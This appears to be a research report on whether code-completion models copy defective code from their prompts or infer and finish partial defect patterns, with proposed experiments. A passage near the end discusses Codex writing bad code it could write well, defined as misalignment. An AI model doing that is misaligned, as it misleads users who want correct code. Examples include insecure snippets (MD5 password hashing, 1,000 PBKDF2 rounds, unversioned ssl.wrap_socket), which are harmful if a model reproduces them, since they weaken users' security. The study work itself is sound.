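# Whether code-completion models copy a defective snippet or infer and finish a partial defect pattern

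## How code completion works and how a defect gets into the prompt

Code completion is a feature of programming editors that suggests code where a developer is typing. Since 2021, many of these suggestions have come from large language models, the kind of system that also runs chatbots. OpenAI's Codex was an early one, and a version of it powered the first GitHub Copilot. When the code around the cursor has a flaw, such a model often writes flawed code too. The model may reproduce flawed text that it received, or it may receive only part of a flawed pattern and supply the rest. Telling the two apart requires knowing exactly what text the model received.

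### From tokens to a suggestion

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a few characters long. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, usually a likely one, appends it and runs the model again. If $x$ is the text the model starts from, the probability of a completion $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is

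$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

No factor in that product measures whether the code is correct. A flawed line scores well if flawed lines tend to follow text like $x$.

The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the token that came next in existing text. To train Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021) collected Python files from 54 million public repositories (a repository is a project's folder of code and its history) and kept 159 GB of them. Public code contains mistakes, so a model that predicts it well will give some probability to those mistakes.

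Companies now train these models further. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) that favours suggestions that compile, follow the project's style and fit the surrounding context. Rewarding style and fit probably helps in a healthy project, but it offers no protection when the surrounding code is defective.

### What the tool sends

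The text $x$ is the prompt, which a program in the editor assembles in the background many times an hour. According to GitHub (2023), Copilot's algorithms select snippets of code and comments from the current file and other sources, rank and filter them, and join what remains into one text. At that time the model could take in about 6,000 characters, so the prompt had to leave out most of a project.

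The prompt includes the code before the completion point, the place where the model is to write. Early versions of Copilot ignored everything after it. That changed with fill-in-the-middle, a training method that Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) studied at OpenAI in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*. They cut a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, moved the middle to the back, and put a special marker token in front of each piece. A model trained on such documents still predicts one token after another from left to right, but by the time it reaches the middle it has already processed the end. To request a completion, the tool sends the code before the completion point, then the code after it, then the marker that opens the middle, and the model writes until it produces an end-of-text token. Bavarian and colleagues found that this training did not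 reduce ordinary left-to-right ability. GitHub reported that, with fill-in-the-middle, developers accepted 10% more Copilot suggestions in relative terms.

Code completion is still a somewhat specialised job. GitHub reports that general chat models do worse at it, inserting code in the wrong place, repeating the text before the cursor or overwriting the text after it. GitHub therefore trains its own completion model. *Mellum* (2025) presents a family of small completion models built by the editor maker JetBrains. Their training covers both fill-in-the-middle and context from elsewhere in the project.

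GitHub's engineers had Copilot search the other files open in the editor for passages resembling the code around the cursor, and add the best matches to the prompt. Suggestions were best when the threshold for a match was very low, and even a poor match was better than none. The current editor works similarly. According to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), the editor first tries to reuse an earlier suggestion and, if it can't, builds a prompt from the current file, the open files and the workspace. It can also offer "next edit" suggestions, which draw on the developer's recent changes and may apply to another part of the file.

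A completion tool fixes the prompt before the model starts, but a coding agent, which is a language model using tools in a loop, chooses its own context as it works. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical run for a failing test, in which the agent runs the tests, looks at the error, searches for the relevant files, opens them, edits, and runs the tests again. Each file and each command's output stays in the model's context for the steps that follow, at least until the context fills up and the software condenses it. The agent's earlier steps therefore determine which code is in its context when it writes, and a task that began with one sentence of instructions can end with dozens of source files there.

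### What counts as a defect

In this report, a defect is any flaw in code. It may be a functional bug, which makes the program do the wrong thing, a security vulnerability, or a maintainability fault, which leaves the program working but makes it harder to change. The definition needs to be broad because the evidence isn't limited to vulnerabilities. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comment Traps*, tested completion tools with 1,000 defective snippets, of which only 207 are vulnerabilities and 340 are maintainability issues.

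The American non-profit MITRE publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard, community-written list of the types of mistake that can make software insecure. Each type has a number. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, passwords or keys written directly into the source code. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes a weakness, a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability, from a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can exploit to do damage. Strictly, a "class" in CWE is one of the more abstract levels of the list, above "base" and "variant", but researchers who test generated code use "CWE class" for any numbered type.

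The glossary also distinguishes "incorrect" from "missing" behaviour. Behaviour is incorrect if the developer tried to do something, such as filtering user input, and got it wrong, and missing if the developer never tried. A missing check leaves no faulty line, so it is hard to say what copying such a defect would mean.

### Three ways to check, and what they miss

The check that takes the least effort is static analysis, which examines code without running it. CodeQL is the tool mentioned most often in this literature. GitHub's *About CodeQL* describes how the tool turns source files into a database of the code's structure and data flow, queries that database, and presents the matches as possible problems. The queries cover correctness, maintainability and readability as well as security, according to GitHub's *CodeQL queries*.

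*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL's output with human reviewers' labels for 1,080 code samples generated by GPT-4o. The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure, while CodeQL passed 80%. CodeQL caught about a third of the vulnerable samples (recall 0.34), and about a third of its alarms were false (precision 0.67). Some misses are inherent in the method, because pattern-based rules cannot find flaws in business logic, missing authorization checks or vulnerabilities that depend on what happens at run time, as *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes.

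In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) had an AI agent try to attack 654 Python samples in which two other analyzers, Bandit and Semgrep, had found nothing. The agent succeeded fully or partly on 95, roughly one in seven. The samples came from collections of security-sensitive and deliberately vulnerable code, so this rate shouldn't be applied to everyday programs. Still, a clean scan seems to be weak evidence that code is secure.

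An analyzer may also detect a flaw written one way but miss the same flaw written another way. A study of copying that relies on the analyzer could then count completions that copy the flaw and overlook those that vary it.

Functional tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Chen and colleagues argued for them over the older practice of measuring how closely generated code resembles a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. They found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. But functional tests check only the inputs they include, and HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released, averages 7.7 tests per problem. Functional tests can also miss security holes entirely. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues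 (2026) prepared web applications with deliberate security holes and made sure that each one still passed all its functional tests.

The third check is to run an exploit against the program and see whether it succeeds. Sun and colleagues, for instance, test for path traversal by sending disguised file paths and checking whether the application returns a file planted outside its permitted folder. A successful exploit shows that the flaw exists and can be used, but a failed one proves little, because another attack might have worked. One flaw can also hide another. One of their applications had both badly protected credentials and a missing authorization check, but the exploit for the credentials did not register because the missing check had already exposed the data.

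### The base rate

Models sometimes write defects even when the prompt does not contain them, and the rate at which they do so is the base rate. Suppose a model writes a certain defect in 40 of 100 attempts when the prompt does not show it, and in 50 of 100 when it does. Showing the defect has raised the rate by ten percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. Forty of the fifty defects would probably have occurred anyway, and even a perfect check for the defect could not identify which ones from the output.

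Code-completion tools can have a high base rate of defects, meaning the rate when the prompt contains no defective snippet. Huang and colleagues cut a known defect out of each of 1,000 real files and asked Copilot and Cursor, another AI editor, to fill the gap. The tools wrote between 394 and 589 defective completions, depending on the tool and the model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024). The rate on code in general is probably lower, because a human had already made a mistake at each of these places and the rest of the file was still written to fit it.

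A base rate can't always be measured. Sun and colleagues could measure one for new web applications by removing all the neighbouring applications. They couldn't do this for missing pieces of existing C and C++ projects, because a piece makes no sense without the project around it, so they compared secure surrounding code with insecure surrounding code instead.

### Three routes into the prompt

A defect gets into the prompt most directly through code the developer is still writing. For example, a developer writes `for i in range(1, len(items)):` when the loop should start at 0, then pauses for a suggestion. Most natural ways of writing the loop's body will now skip the first item. The tool can hardly leave this line out of the prompt, because it is the text the model has to continue.

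A defect can also enter the prompt through commented-out code, which a developer has disabled by putting comment marks in front of it, perhaps to try an alternative or keep an old version. This code never runs, but it goes into the prompt like any other text. Huang and colleagues looked for it in 6,403 Python repositories on GitHub, all with more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and with changes made after December 2022. They removed the marks from each comment and counted it as code if the result parsed as Python and contained a programming construct such as a loop or a condition. By this measure, 84.62% of the repositories and 13.09% of the roughly one million files contained commented-out code.

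Huang and colleagues then uncommented the code and ran CodeQL on it. CodeQL flagged 10,824 of the 51,077 commented-out lines they could scan, or 21.19%, as defective. The scan covered only about 5% of the more than one million commented-out lines found in the survey, partly because restoring old code often breaks a file's syntax and they left such files out. They suspect that 21.19% is an undercount. It could also be an overcount, because restoring dead code changes how data moves through the file and might create problems that CodeQL then reports. It seems safe to conclude that commented-out code is common and that a fair amount of it is flawed, but not that a fifth of it is.

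When Huang and colleagues looked for live code that closely resembled a commented-out snippet in the same file, they found the snippet one to eight lines above the live code in 62.98% of cases. A completion tool working at that spot would almost certainly include the snippet in its prompt.

The last route into the prompt is similar code elsewhere in the repository. A completion tool that searches open files for matches will find it, and an agent looking for an example to follow may find it too. The VS Code team recommends deliberately keeping a small, correct example open in a related file, but warns that suggestions "can repeat mistakes in surrounding code as well as useful patterns". Sun and colleagues took 804 known memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects and searched each repository for code resembling the flawed site. They found some for 253 of the flaws, a little under a third. The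 search matched similar code whether or not it was flawed, so the share with a second vulnerable site must be smaller.

### Copied or completed

Here is a case adapted from Huang and colleagues. A file contains these commented-out lines, and the developer asks for a suggestion just below them:

```python
# ssl_s = ssl.wrap_socket(s,
#                         cert_reqs=ssl.CERT_REQUIRED,
#                         ca_certs='server_cert.pem')
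```

The old, commented-out code encrypts a network connection without specifying the protocol version, so the program may use an outdated and insecure one (CWE-327). If the model writes the same three lines without the comment marks, it has copied the defect. If the comment instead breaks off after `CERT_REQUIRED,`, the call is unfinished and could still include a version setting. A model that completes the call without one has produced an omission that the prompt did not contain. It may have extended the pattern in the fragment, or it might have written the same call without the comment.

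A developer who wants to prevent the defect needs to know whether the model copied it or completed a partial pattern. A fairly simple filter could work against copying, either by comparing each suggestion with the prompt and blocking long matches with code that a scanner has flagged, or by deleting the flagged code before the tool builds the prompt. If the model completed a pattern, the comparison finds no match for the part that completes the defect, and the scanner may have nothing to flag in the prompt, because half a function call doesn't parse. The developer then has to check the new code itself with static analysis, tests or exploits, all of which miss some defects. If the model would have left out the version anyway, cleaning up the comment won't help.

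## What counts as copying and what counts as completing a pattern

Most of a defective snippet is ordinary code. In `for i in range(1, len(items)):`, only the `1` is wrong if the loop should cover every item, so a model that reproduces only the rest of the line has not reproduced the defect. The `1` is the deciding part, meaning the smallest piece of the snippet that a programmer would have to change to repair it. If the defect is missing code, the deciding part is the omission. Some defects have several equally small repairs, so a researcher should choose the deciding part before looking at any output.

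### A notation for snippets and outputs

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) split a text into a prefix and a suffix, give the model the prefix and check whether it produces the suffix. A defective snippet can be written in their notation as $d = [p \,\|\, s]$, where $p$ is its first part and $s$ is the remainder. The deciding part is $k$. As before, $x$ is the whole prompt and $y$ is the output.

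If $x$ contains all of $d$, the model can copy $k$ wherever it lies. If $x$ contains only $p$, the position of $k$ matters. With $k$ in $p$, the model can still copy the defect, however much of the snippet is gone. With $k$ in $s$, it has to get $k$ from somewhere else. (That assumes $k$ doesn't also occur elsewhere in $x$, as it will if the developer made the same mistake twice.)

It helps to compare $y$ with $p$ and $s$ separately. For near matches, Liu and colleagues use a measure based on edit distance, which for the remainder gives

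$$\mathrm{sim}(y,s) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(y,s)}{\max(|y|,|s|)},$$

where $\mathrm{lev}$ is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. If the prompt held only $p$ and the output closely matches $s$, the model has produced text that it was not shown. The score can't reveal where that text came from.

Finding the cause takes a second prompt. Let $D$ stand for "the output has the defect" and let $x'$ be an edited version of $x$. The effect of the edit is

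$$\Delta = P(D \mid x) - P(D \mid x').$$

The explanations below differ in which edits should make $\Delta$ large.

### Six explanations for one defect

In verbatim copying, the model reproduces a run of text from the prompt, including whichever token determines whether the code is defective. Changing the `1` in the snippet to a `3` makes the new loop start at 3 too, and renaming `items` puts the new name in the output.

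Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, used this property to separate copying from inference. They gave open code models a programming exercise with one unfinished function above it, and varied the placeholder in that function's body. A model that only inferred that the file contained unfinished exercises should sometimes write `# Your code here`, the placeholder that models write most often by default. But when the function above ended in `raise NotImplementedError`, the median model wrote that exact line on 97% of tasks and almost never wrote a different placeholder. An unfinished function isn't quite a bug, but the same reasoning applies to bugs.

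A near-copy keeps the deciding part of the snippet, here the `1`, and changes something else, usually the names. Its variables come from the code around the completion point, so renaming the variables in the snippet makes little difference to the output.

Pattern completion produces a deciding part that the prompt does not contain. In one form, the model finishes a fragment. The prompt contains $p$, and the model supplies $s$, which includes the deciding part. The prompt shows no deciding token to change, so the output has to depend on $p$. Replacing $p$ with the first part of correct code for the same job should make the defect less likely. In the other form, the model applies a shown flaw to different code. For example, the prompt contains the `range(1, ...)` loop, and the model writes a `while` loop that counts down and stops before index 0. Both loops skip the first item, but the faulty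 text is new. The effect should persist when the shown loop is reworded with its fault intact and disappear when the fault is corrected.

Zhang and colleagues also found something close to the fragment case. The prompts contained no unfinished function, but the median model wrote a placeholder on 61.8% of tasks under headers such as one naming a homework starter file, compared with 18.2% under headers that announced reference solutions. Some of these headers contained instructions, so the models might just have been following them. But changing only a directory name, from a project to a homework folder, still raised the placeholder rate by a median of 16.9 percentage points.

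In recall from training, the defect comes from the model's weights. GitHub (2021) called this "rote learning" in an early look at Copilot. Deleting the shown defect leaves the output as it was, provided the prompt still identifies the stored code. What would change the output is different training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turn this into a definition. For a training document $z$, a measure $M$ of how well a model predicts $z$, and models $A(S)$ trained on random subsets $S$ of the data,

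$$\mathrm{mem}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni z}[M(A(S), z)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni z}[M(A(S), z)].$$

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" measures how much better a model predicts a text when that text is in its training data. It estimates this by training 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, which is not feasible for a commercial code model. Text with many near-duplicates scores low because leaving out one copy changes little, so a bug that occurs in thousands of files is hard to trace to any one of them.

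Recall need not be word for word, either. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes reciting, the near-verbatim replay of a stored text, from retrieving, in which a model rebuilds a known algorithm and can express it in a form it has never seen. New variable names in the output therefore don't rule out recall.

Editing the shown snippet does not change the base rate. Recall overlaps with the base rate, because a model that recalls a bug without help from the snippet will also write it in the control condition. Only a change to the training data could separate recall from the base rate.

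Finally, bad code in the prompt may cause a general drop in quality. Chen and colleagues gave Codex three solved problems followed by a new one. Codex did worse when the three solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. The prompt contained no faulty solution to the new problem that Codex could copy. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the drop to the training data, where buggy code is likely to precede more buggy code. Chen and colleagues considered another explanation, that the model performs worse on unusual input, but thought it a minor factor because such bugs are common in public code.

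If seeing a bug lowers quality in general, replacing it with an unrelated bug should still produce the extra defects. Chen and colleagues measured failed solutions, not types of bug, so part of the gap they found could still come from the model applying the same kind of mistake to new code. Sun and colleagues found that security fell by 3.4% on average when coding agents worked next to insecure applications unrelated to the task, and this result is ambiguous in the same way.

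The table gives the idealised effect of three edits on how often the original defect appears. A real experiment would have to average over many outputs.

| Explanation | Correct the deciding part in the prompt | Replace the snippet with an unrelated defect | Rename the snippet's variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | Falls to the base rate | Falls to the base rate | No change, but the output has the new names |
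| Near-copying | Falls to the base rate | Falls to the base rate | Little change |
| Pattern completion from a fragment | Nothing to correct | Falls to the base rate | Little change |
| Pattern completion in different code | Falls to the base rate | Falls to the base rate | Little change |
| Recall from training | No change | No change if other cues remain | May fall if the names were the cue |
| Base rate | No change | No change | No change |
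| General drop in quality | Falls if no other bad code remains | Stays high | No change |

### Code clones as a scale of similarity

Software engineers classify similar pieces of code, called clones, into four types by how closely they resemble each other. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) applies this scale to model output. Type 1 clones are identical except for whitespace, comments and layout. Type 2 clones also differ in names, types or literal values such as numbers. Type 3 clones differ in some statements, and Type 4 clones do the same job with different syntax. *Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models* (2024) divides Type 3 into bands starting at 90%, 70% and 50% similarity. It merges Type 3 clones below 50% with Type 4 and calls the classification of these two types controversial.

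Roughly, verbatim copying yields Type 1 clones and near-copying yields Type 2 or close Type 3. But the scale ignores whether two snippets differ in the deciding part, the code that determines whether the bug is present. `range(1, n)` and `range(0, n)` differ only in a literal, which makes them Type 2 clones, though one has the bug and the other may be its repair. Even Type 1 clones can differ in this way, because Type 1 disregards layout, and in Python the indentation of a `return` determines whether a loop stops after one pass. It seems better to check for the deciding part first and then grade the similarity of the rest. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) partly does this by comparing each generated line with both the historical buggy line and its repair. An output nearer to the buggy line counts as "bug-close", and an exact match counts as "bug-identical".

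The scale also does not show what caused a match. Gurioli and colleagues search only for Type 1 and Type 2 sources, because a looser match may be a reworking of one source or a generalisation over many. They note that similarity to a training file does not establish memorization. *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning* (2022) describes a wrong prediction that reused the structure of a training snippet but changed `category` to `categorySource`. Someone who found similar code in the prompt could easily have taken the prediction for a near-copy.

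### Five hard cases

An off-by-one loop with renamed variables is the easiest. The comment is in the prompt and the live code is the output:

```python
# for i in range(1, len(items)):
#     total += items[i]

for j in range(1, len(prices)):
    cost += prices[j]
```

This is near-copying if the output follows the number shown. If the comment started at 2 and the model still wrote 1, the 1 would have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the many correct loops that start at 1.

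With a missing argument, there is no faulty text to follow:

```python
# r = requests.get(feed_url)
# data = r.json()

resp = requests.get(user_url)
profile = resp.json()
```

Neither call sets a time limit, so the program can hang if the server never answers. The defect is an omission, so no character in the shown call is wrong. The closing bracket comes closest to being the deciding token, because the call could still receive a `timeout` until then. But closing brackets are among the most predictable tokens in code, so finding one in both calls proves nothing. A more useful test is to add `timeout=10` to the call in the comment and see whether the new call gets a time limit too. If it does, the original output depended on the omission, and it is reasonable to call that near-copying when the new call otherwise matches the old one. If the comment breaks off before the bracket, as in the `ssl.wrap_socket`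 example, leaving out the time limit would be pattern completion or the base rate.

Models can reproduce an empty function body. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang and colleagues placed a function with no body above the task. Two of the models they tested left the new function's body empty on at least 93% of tasks. Most of the others behaved much as they did with no function above the task.

Defects by omission are too common to ignore. *Dissection of a Bug Dataset* (2018), which examines 395 repairs of real Java bugs, lists the missing null-check (a test that a value exists before the program uses it) as a separate repair pattern. Omissions are awkward to compare as text, though. Guo and colleagues excluded bugs whose repair added or deleted code, leaving 546 of 697, so their rates of identical output don't cover forgotten checks.

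A fragment may still contain the deciding part:

```python
# h = hashlib.md5(password.encode())
# digest = h.hexdigest()
# --- the snippet is cut here ---
# if digest == user.password_hash:
#     login(user)
```

MD5 is a fast, outdated hash function, so stolen password hashes made with it are easy to crack. If the prompt contains only the first two lines and the model writes all four, it has completed the snippet but copied the defect, because `md5` was already in the prompt. Huang and colleagues removed the last half of the characters from each snippet, regardless of where the deciding part was. A defective output after such a cut could be either copying or pattern completion, depending on whether the deciding part was still in the prompt.

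Some idioms have only one natural continuation:

```python
# def mean(xs):
#     return sum(xs) /

def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The function crashes on an empty list. Almost any programmer or model would write the same line without the comment, so the line is weak evidence that the model was finishing a defective fragment, even though the comment breaks off before the division is complete. If the line would appear 98% of the time without the comment, the comment can raise that by at most two percentage points. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) make a related point about memorization in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. A model can reproduce a sequence exactly without having seen it if the pattern has only one logical continuation. They test simple cases, mainly repetition and counting, but note that any stereotyped pattern may allow this.

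The last case, adapted from Guo and colleagues, involves a fragment that may prompt recall of a known file:

```java
static boolean equal(GeneralPath p1, GeneralPath p2) {
    PathIterator iterator1 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
    PathIterator iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
```

The last line should use `p2`. The original developers made this mistake and later fixed it, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when asked to continue the code. Guo and colleagues take such exact matches as a sign that the model memorized the project. That is plausible, but the model could also have produced the bug by copying the correct line above and changing only the iterator's number. Renaming `p1` and `p2` throughout the prompt might help distinguish the two explanations, since it would disrupt recall of a memorized text more than copying from the prompt, though a model can still recall code after the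 names change.

An exact match with a known file is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. Liu and colleagues collected 50-token training sequences for which a model, given the first half, reproduced the second half word for word. They deleted these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Some of the sequences had near-duplicates or overlapping pieces left in the data, and others were predictable. Stricter filtering reduced the share to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design with another model and found that licences and other boilerplate were common among the memorized texts. A model can probably produce a short line of idiomatic Java independently more easily than a random 25-token passage.

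### Why the explanations mix

Different tokens in a completion can have different sources. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave Codex a problem preceded by a wrong solution, which consisted of the first lines of a correct solution followed by irrelevant lines. In one version, the irrelevant lines ended in `return tmp`. Codex wrote that line in 26% to 46% of its solutions, depending on how much of the correct solution it received, but reproduced the whole wrong function in only 7% to 12%. Most of the solutions with the copied line therefore combined it with other code. Labeling a whole completion "copied" or "not copied" would hide this mix, so the label should apply to the part that determines whether the code is defective.

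A single token can have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a bug appears in a comment in the prompt, the model has also memorized it from a training file, and either source would be enough to reproduce it. Deleting the comment then changes nothing, which looks like pure recall. Retraining without the file also changes nothing while the comment is there, which looks like pure copying. Editing the prompt measures what the snippet adds to the model's other sources, but not what share of the defect came from each source.

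### What "infer" means here

Huang and colleagues write that Copilot and Cursor "actively reason to complete incomplete defect patterns". Inferring a defect in the counterfactual sense requires only that a fragment make the missing part that decides whether the code is defective more likely. The homework folder in *Solution or Skeleton?* had this kind of effect, which a statistical link in the training data between such folders and unfinished functions would be enough to explain. The model need not represent the result as unfinished, let alone aim to leave it that way.

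Chen and colleagues had the same problem of wording with Codex. They thought it unclear how far such a model can have intentions, and suggested describing it as "trying" to continue the prompt rather than "trying" to be helpful. They then defined misalignment by testable conditions instead of intention. Roughly, a model is misaligned if it writes bad code when the user wants good code, even though it can write good code and can tell which of the two a user wants. Codex did better after correct examples, which is decent evidence that it could write good code. For the ability to tell what users want, they relied on the assumption that fine-tuning could easily teach the model to detect an instruction to write correct code.

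Evidence that a model recognises a flaw and reproduces it anyway should at least show the same model pointing out the flaw when asked to review the code. Even then, the model might not use that ability when it completes the line.

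## Experiments that can separate copying from pattern completion

Suppose a model writes a defect in 33% of completions when the prompt contains only harmless code, and in 49% when it contains a defective snippet. Copying, pattern completion, a general drop in quality, and recall triggered by the snippet would each explain the rise, so counting defects isn't enough to tell them apart.

Copying can also look like inference in tests of reasoning. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) uses text games to test whether models can work out a rule from examples. On one kind of task, the success rate closely followed the rate expected from guessing among the items shown in the prompt, so copying alone could explain scores that looked like partial learning of the rule.

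What helps is a prompt for which copying and pattern completion predict different outputs.

### Ten versions of a prompt

Take a file with this disabled line, in which the developer asks for new code that hashes a user's password:

```python
# key = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", pw, salt, 1000)
```

The function scrambles a password for storage by running a hash many times, and the last argument sets the number of rounds. With only 1,000 rounds, someone who steals the stored hashes can test guesses quickly. Raising the number to 600,000 would fix the line, so `1000` is the part that makes it defective.

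Leaving the defective line out of the prompt gives the base rate of defects, but it also shortens the prompt. A second control therefore replaces the line with harmless code of equal length. Huang and colleagues ran both controls, using randomly chosen, defect-free commented-out code for the second. With harmless code above the completion point, Copilot produced about as many defects as with nothing inserted. In Cursor, and in Copilot when the code came below the completion point, the number of defects often differed from the number with nothing inserted, so inserting nothing would have been a poor baseline on its own.

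*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the subject of the inserted code also matters, using 145 tasks built from real vulnerabilities. It changed one piece of context at a time and kept the task and the tests fixed. Adding security-themed code from an unrelated project had almost no effect, but adding one example with the same weakness as the target raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points.

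The closest control is the secure version of the same snippet, here with `600000` in place of `1000`, which keeps the length, subject and names the same. It isn't neutral, because the model can copy the secure number. The gap between the secure and defective versions, which Sun and colleagues measure for whole repositories, therefore combines the benefit of a good example with the harm of a bad one. Comparing each version with harmless code separates the two effects.

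The full defect produces the raised rate that needs explaining. The model can still copy the number from a snippet cut just after `1000`, but not from one cut just before it. However, the secure version cut before the number is identical, so nothing in the fragment indicates a low number unless code in this style happened to use few rounds in the training data. A better test of pattern completion needs a defect whose earlier part already differs from correct code, for example by using an outdated function such as `ssl.wrap_socket`. Huang and colleagues cut snippets at half their length, which doesn't guarantee such a difference.

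Renaming `key` and `pw` in the snippet helps identify verbatim copying, but names also affect models in other ways. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed variables and functions without changing what the programs did. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative, and misleading names biased the models' answers towards the wrong meaning. The new names should therefore be as natural as the old ones, and the secure version needs the same renaming.

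Changing a constant may be the most informative edit for the effort. An example is changing `1000` to `1370`, which is still far too low but which a model would rarely write by default. A model that copies will write `1370`. One that has only picked up that the project uses few rounds might write `1000` or `2000` instead. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) applies similar edits to image classification, shuffling the labels in the examples or replacing them with arbitrary tokens. It records how often the model's answer matches the label of the latest example. If shuffling the labels makes no difference, the model isn't using the way the examples pair images with labels.

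An experiment can also carry the flaw over to a different task. If the new code must call `hashlib.scrypt`, a password function whose cost setting must be a power of two, a copied `1000` would crash the program. A valid but weak setting such as `256` would repeat the flaw in a form the prompt does not contain.

Finally, an invented library rules out recall of the library's own code, because no training file contains it. The prompt could look like this:

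```python
# quorvex.seal: turns must be at least 10 * limit
# quorvex.seal(pin, limit=12, turns=24)
# quorvex.seal(code, limit=20, turns=40)
quorvex.seal(token, limit=31, turns=
```

Both disabled calls set `turns` to twice the limit, but the rule requires ten times. Copying the nearest call gives `40`, extending the flawed pattern gives `62`, and following the rule gives `310` or more. Neither `62` nor `310` appears in the prompt, so the model can't have copied them.

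The table lists what each explanation predicts. "Raised" means that the defect is more common than the base rate, which is how often the model produces it without the snippet. The base rate will differ for the `scrypt` task and the invented library, so each needs its own control.

| Prompt | Copying | Pattern completion | Recall from training | General drop in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snippet | Base rate | Base rate | Base rate | Base rate |
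| Harmless code of equal length | Base rate | Base rate | Base rate | Base rate |
| Secure version | Base rate or lower | Base rate or lower | Raised if the line is a cue | Base rate |
| Full defect | Raised | Raised | Raised if the line is a cue | Raised, with other defects too |
| Cut after `1000` | Raised | Raised | Raised if the line is a cue | Raised |
| Cut before `1000` | Base rate | Raised if the fragment hints at the flaw | Raised if the fragment is a cue | Base rate |
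| Renamed variables | Raised; verbatim copies have the new names | Raised | May fall | Raised |
| `1000` changed to `1370` | `1370` | Various low numbers | The number in the training file | Various defects |
| `scrypt` task | An invalid `1000`, or base rate | Raised, with valid weak settings | Base rate | Raised |
| Invented library | `40` | `62` | Ruled out | Various wrong numbers |

No single row is enough to distinguish copying from pattern completion. For instance, a higher rate after the early cut could come from pattern completion or from recall, and the invented library is needed to tell them apart.

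### Measuring how close an output is

Some of these predictions concern the text of the output, which calls for a measure of similarity. The longest common run is the longest unbroken sequence of tokens that the snippet and the output share. Edit similarity is the measure defined earlier for the remainder of a snippet, applied here to the whole line. Here are both for three possible outputs, compared with the password line and counting each name, number, string and punctuation mark as one token:

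| Output | Longest common run | Edit similarity | Defective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `digest = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password, salt, 1000)` | 7 tokens | 0.86 | Yes |
| `key = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", pw, salt, 600000)` | 12 tokens | 0.93 | No |
| `digest = hashlib.scrypt(password, salt=salt, n=256, r=8, p=1)` | 3 tokens | 0.33 | Yes |

The repaired line scores higher on both measures than the near-copy that keeps the defect. Even in the near-copy, the longest common run ends before `1000`. A researcher who called every output scoring above 0.9 a copied defect would mislabel the repaired line as one and miss the near-copy.

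Syntax-tree similarity compares the structure of two programs. A parser turns each program into a tree of calls, arguments and statements, and the score depends on how many edits it takes to turn one tree into the other. *Code Roulette* (2025) uses such a measure, scaled from 0 to 1, to study how small changes to a prompt alter the generated code. It warns that programs with similar structures can behave differently. If the measure ignores names and values, the first two outputs in the table both get a perfect score.

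Conversely, similarity measures can miss copied code that has been rewritten. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026) tested several measures on code that language models had paraphrased. Edit distance did by far the worst, probably because paraphrasing reorders instructions, while measures that count shared fragments regardless of order did much better. A low edit similarity is therefore weak evidence against copying. Other methods compare learned numerical representations of code or the values that variables take as a program runs, according to *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026). Scores based on learned representations can be too uniformly high to identify copying. In *Code Roulette*, one such score stayed between 0.96 and 1.0.

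### Comparing outcomes on the same prompts

Some prompts invite a defect much more than others, so it pays to run every version on the same set of files and compare each file with itself. McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no outcomes. Let $b$ be the number of files that get the defect only under condition A, and $c$ the number that get it only under condition B. Then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

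which the researcher compares with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Files with the same outcome under both conditions drop out, because they carry no information about the difference. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the test to 164 programming problems that models solved under 27 different prompt conditions. When $b+c$ is small, an exact version is safer. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains, it treats each file whose outcome changed as the toss of a fair coin and asks how surprising the split between $b$ and $c$ would be.

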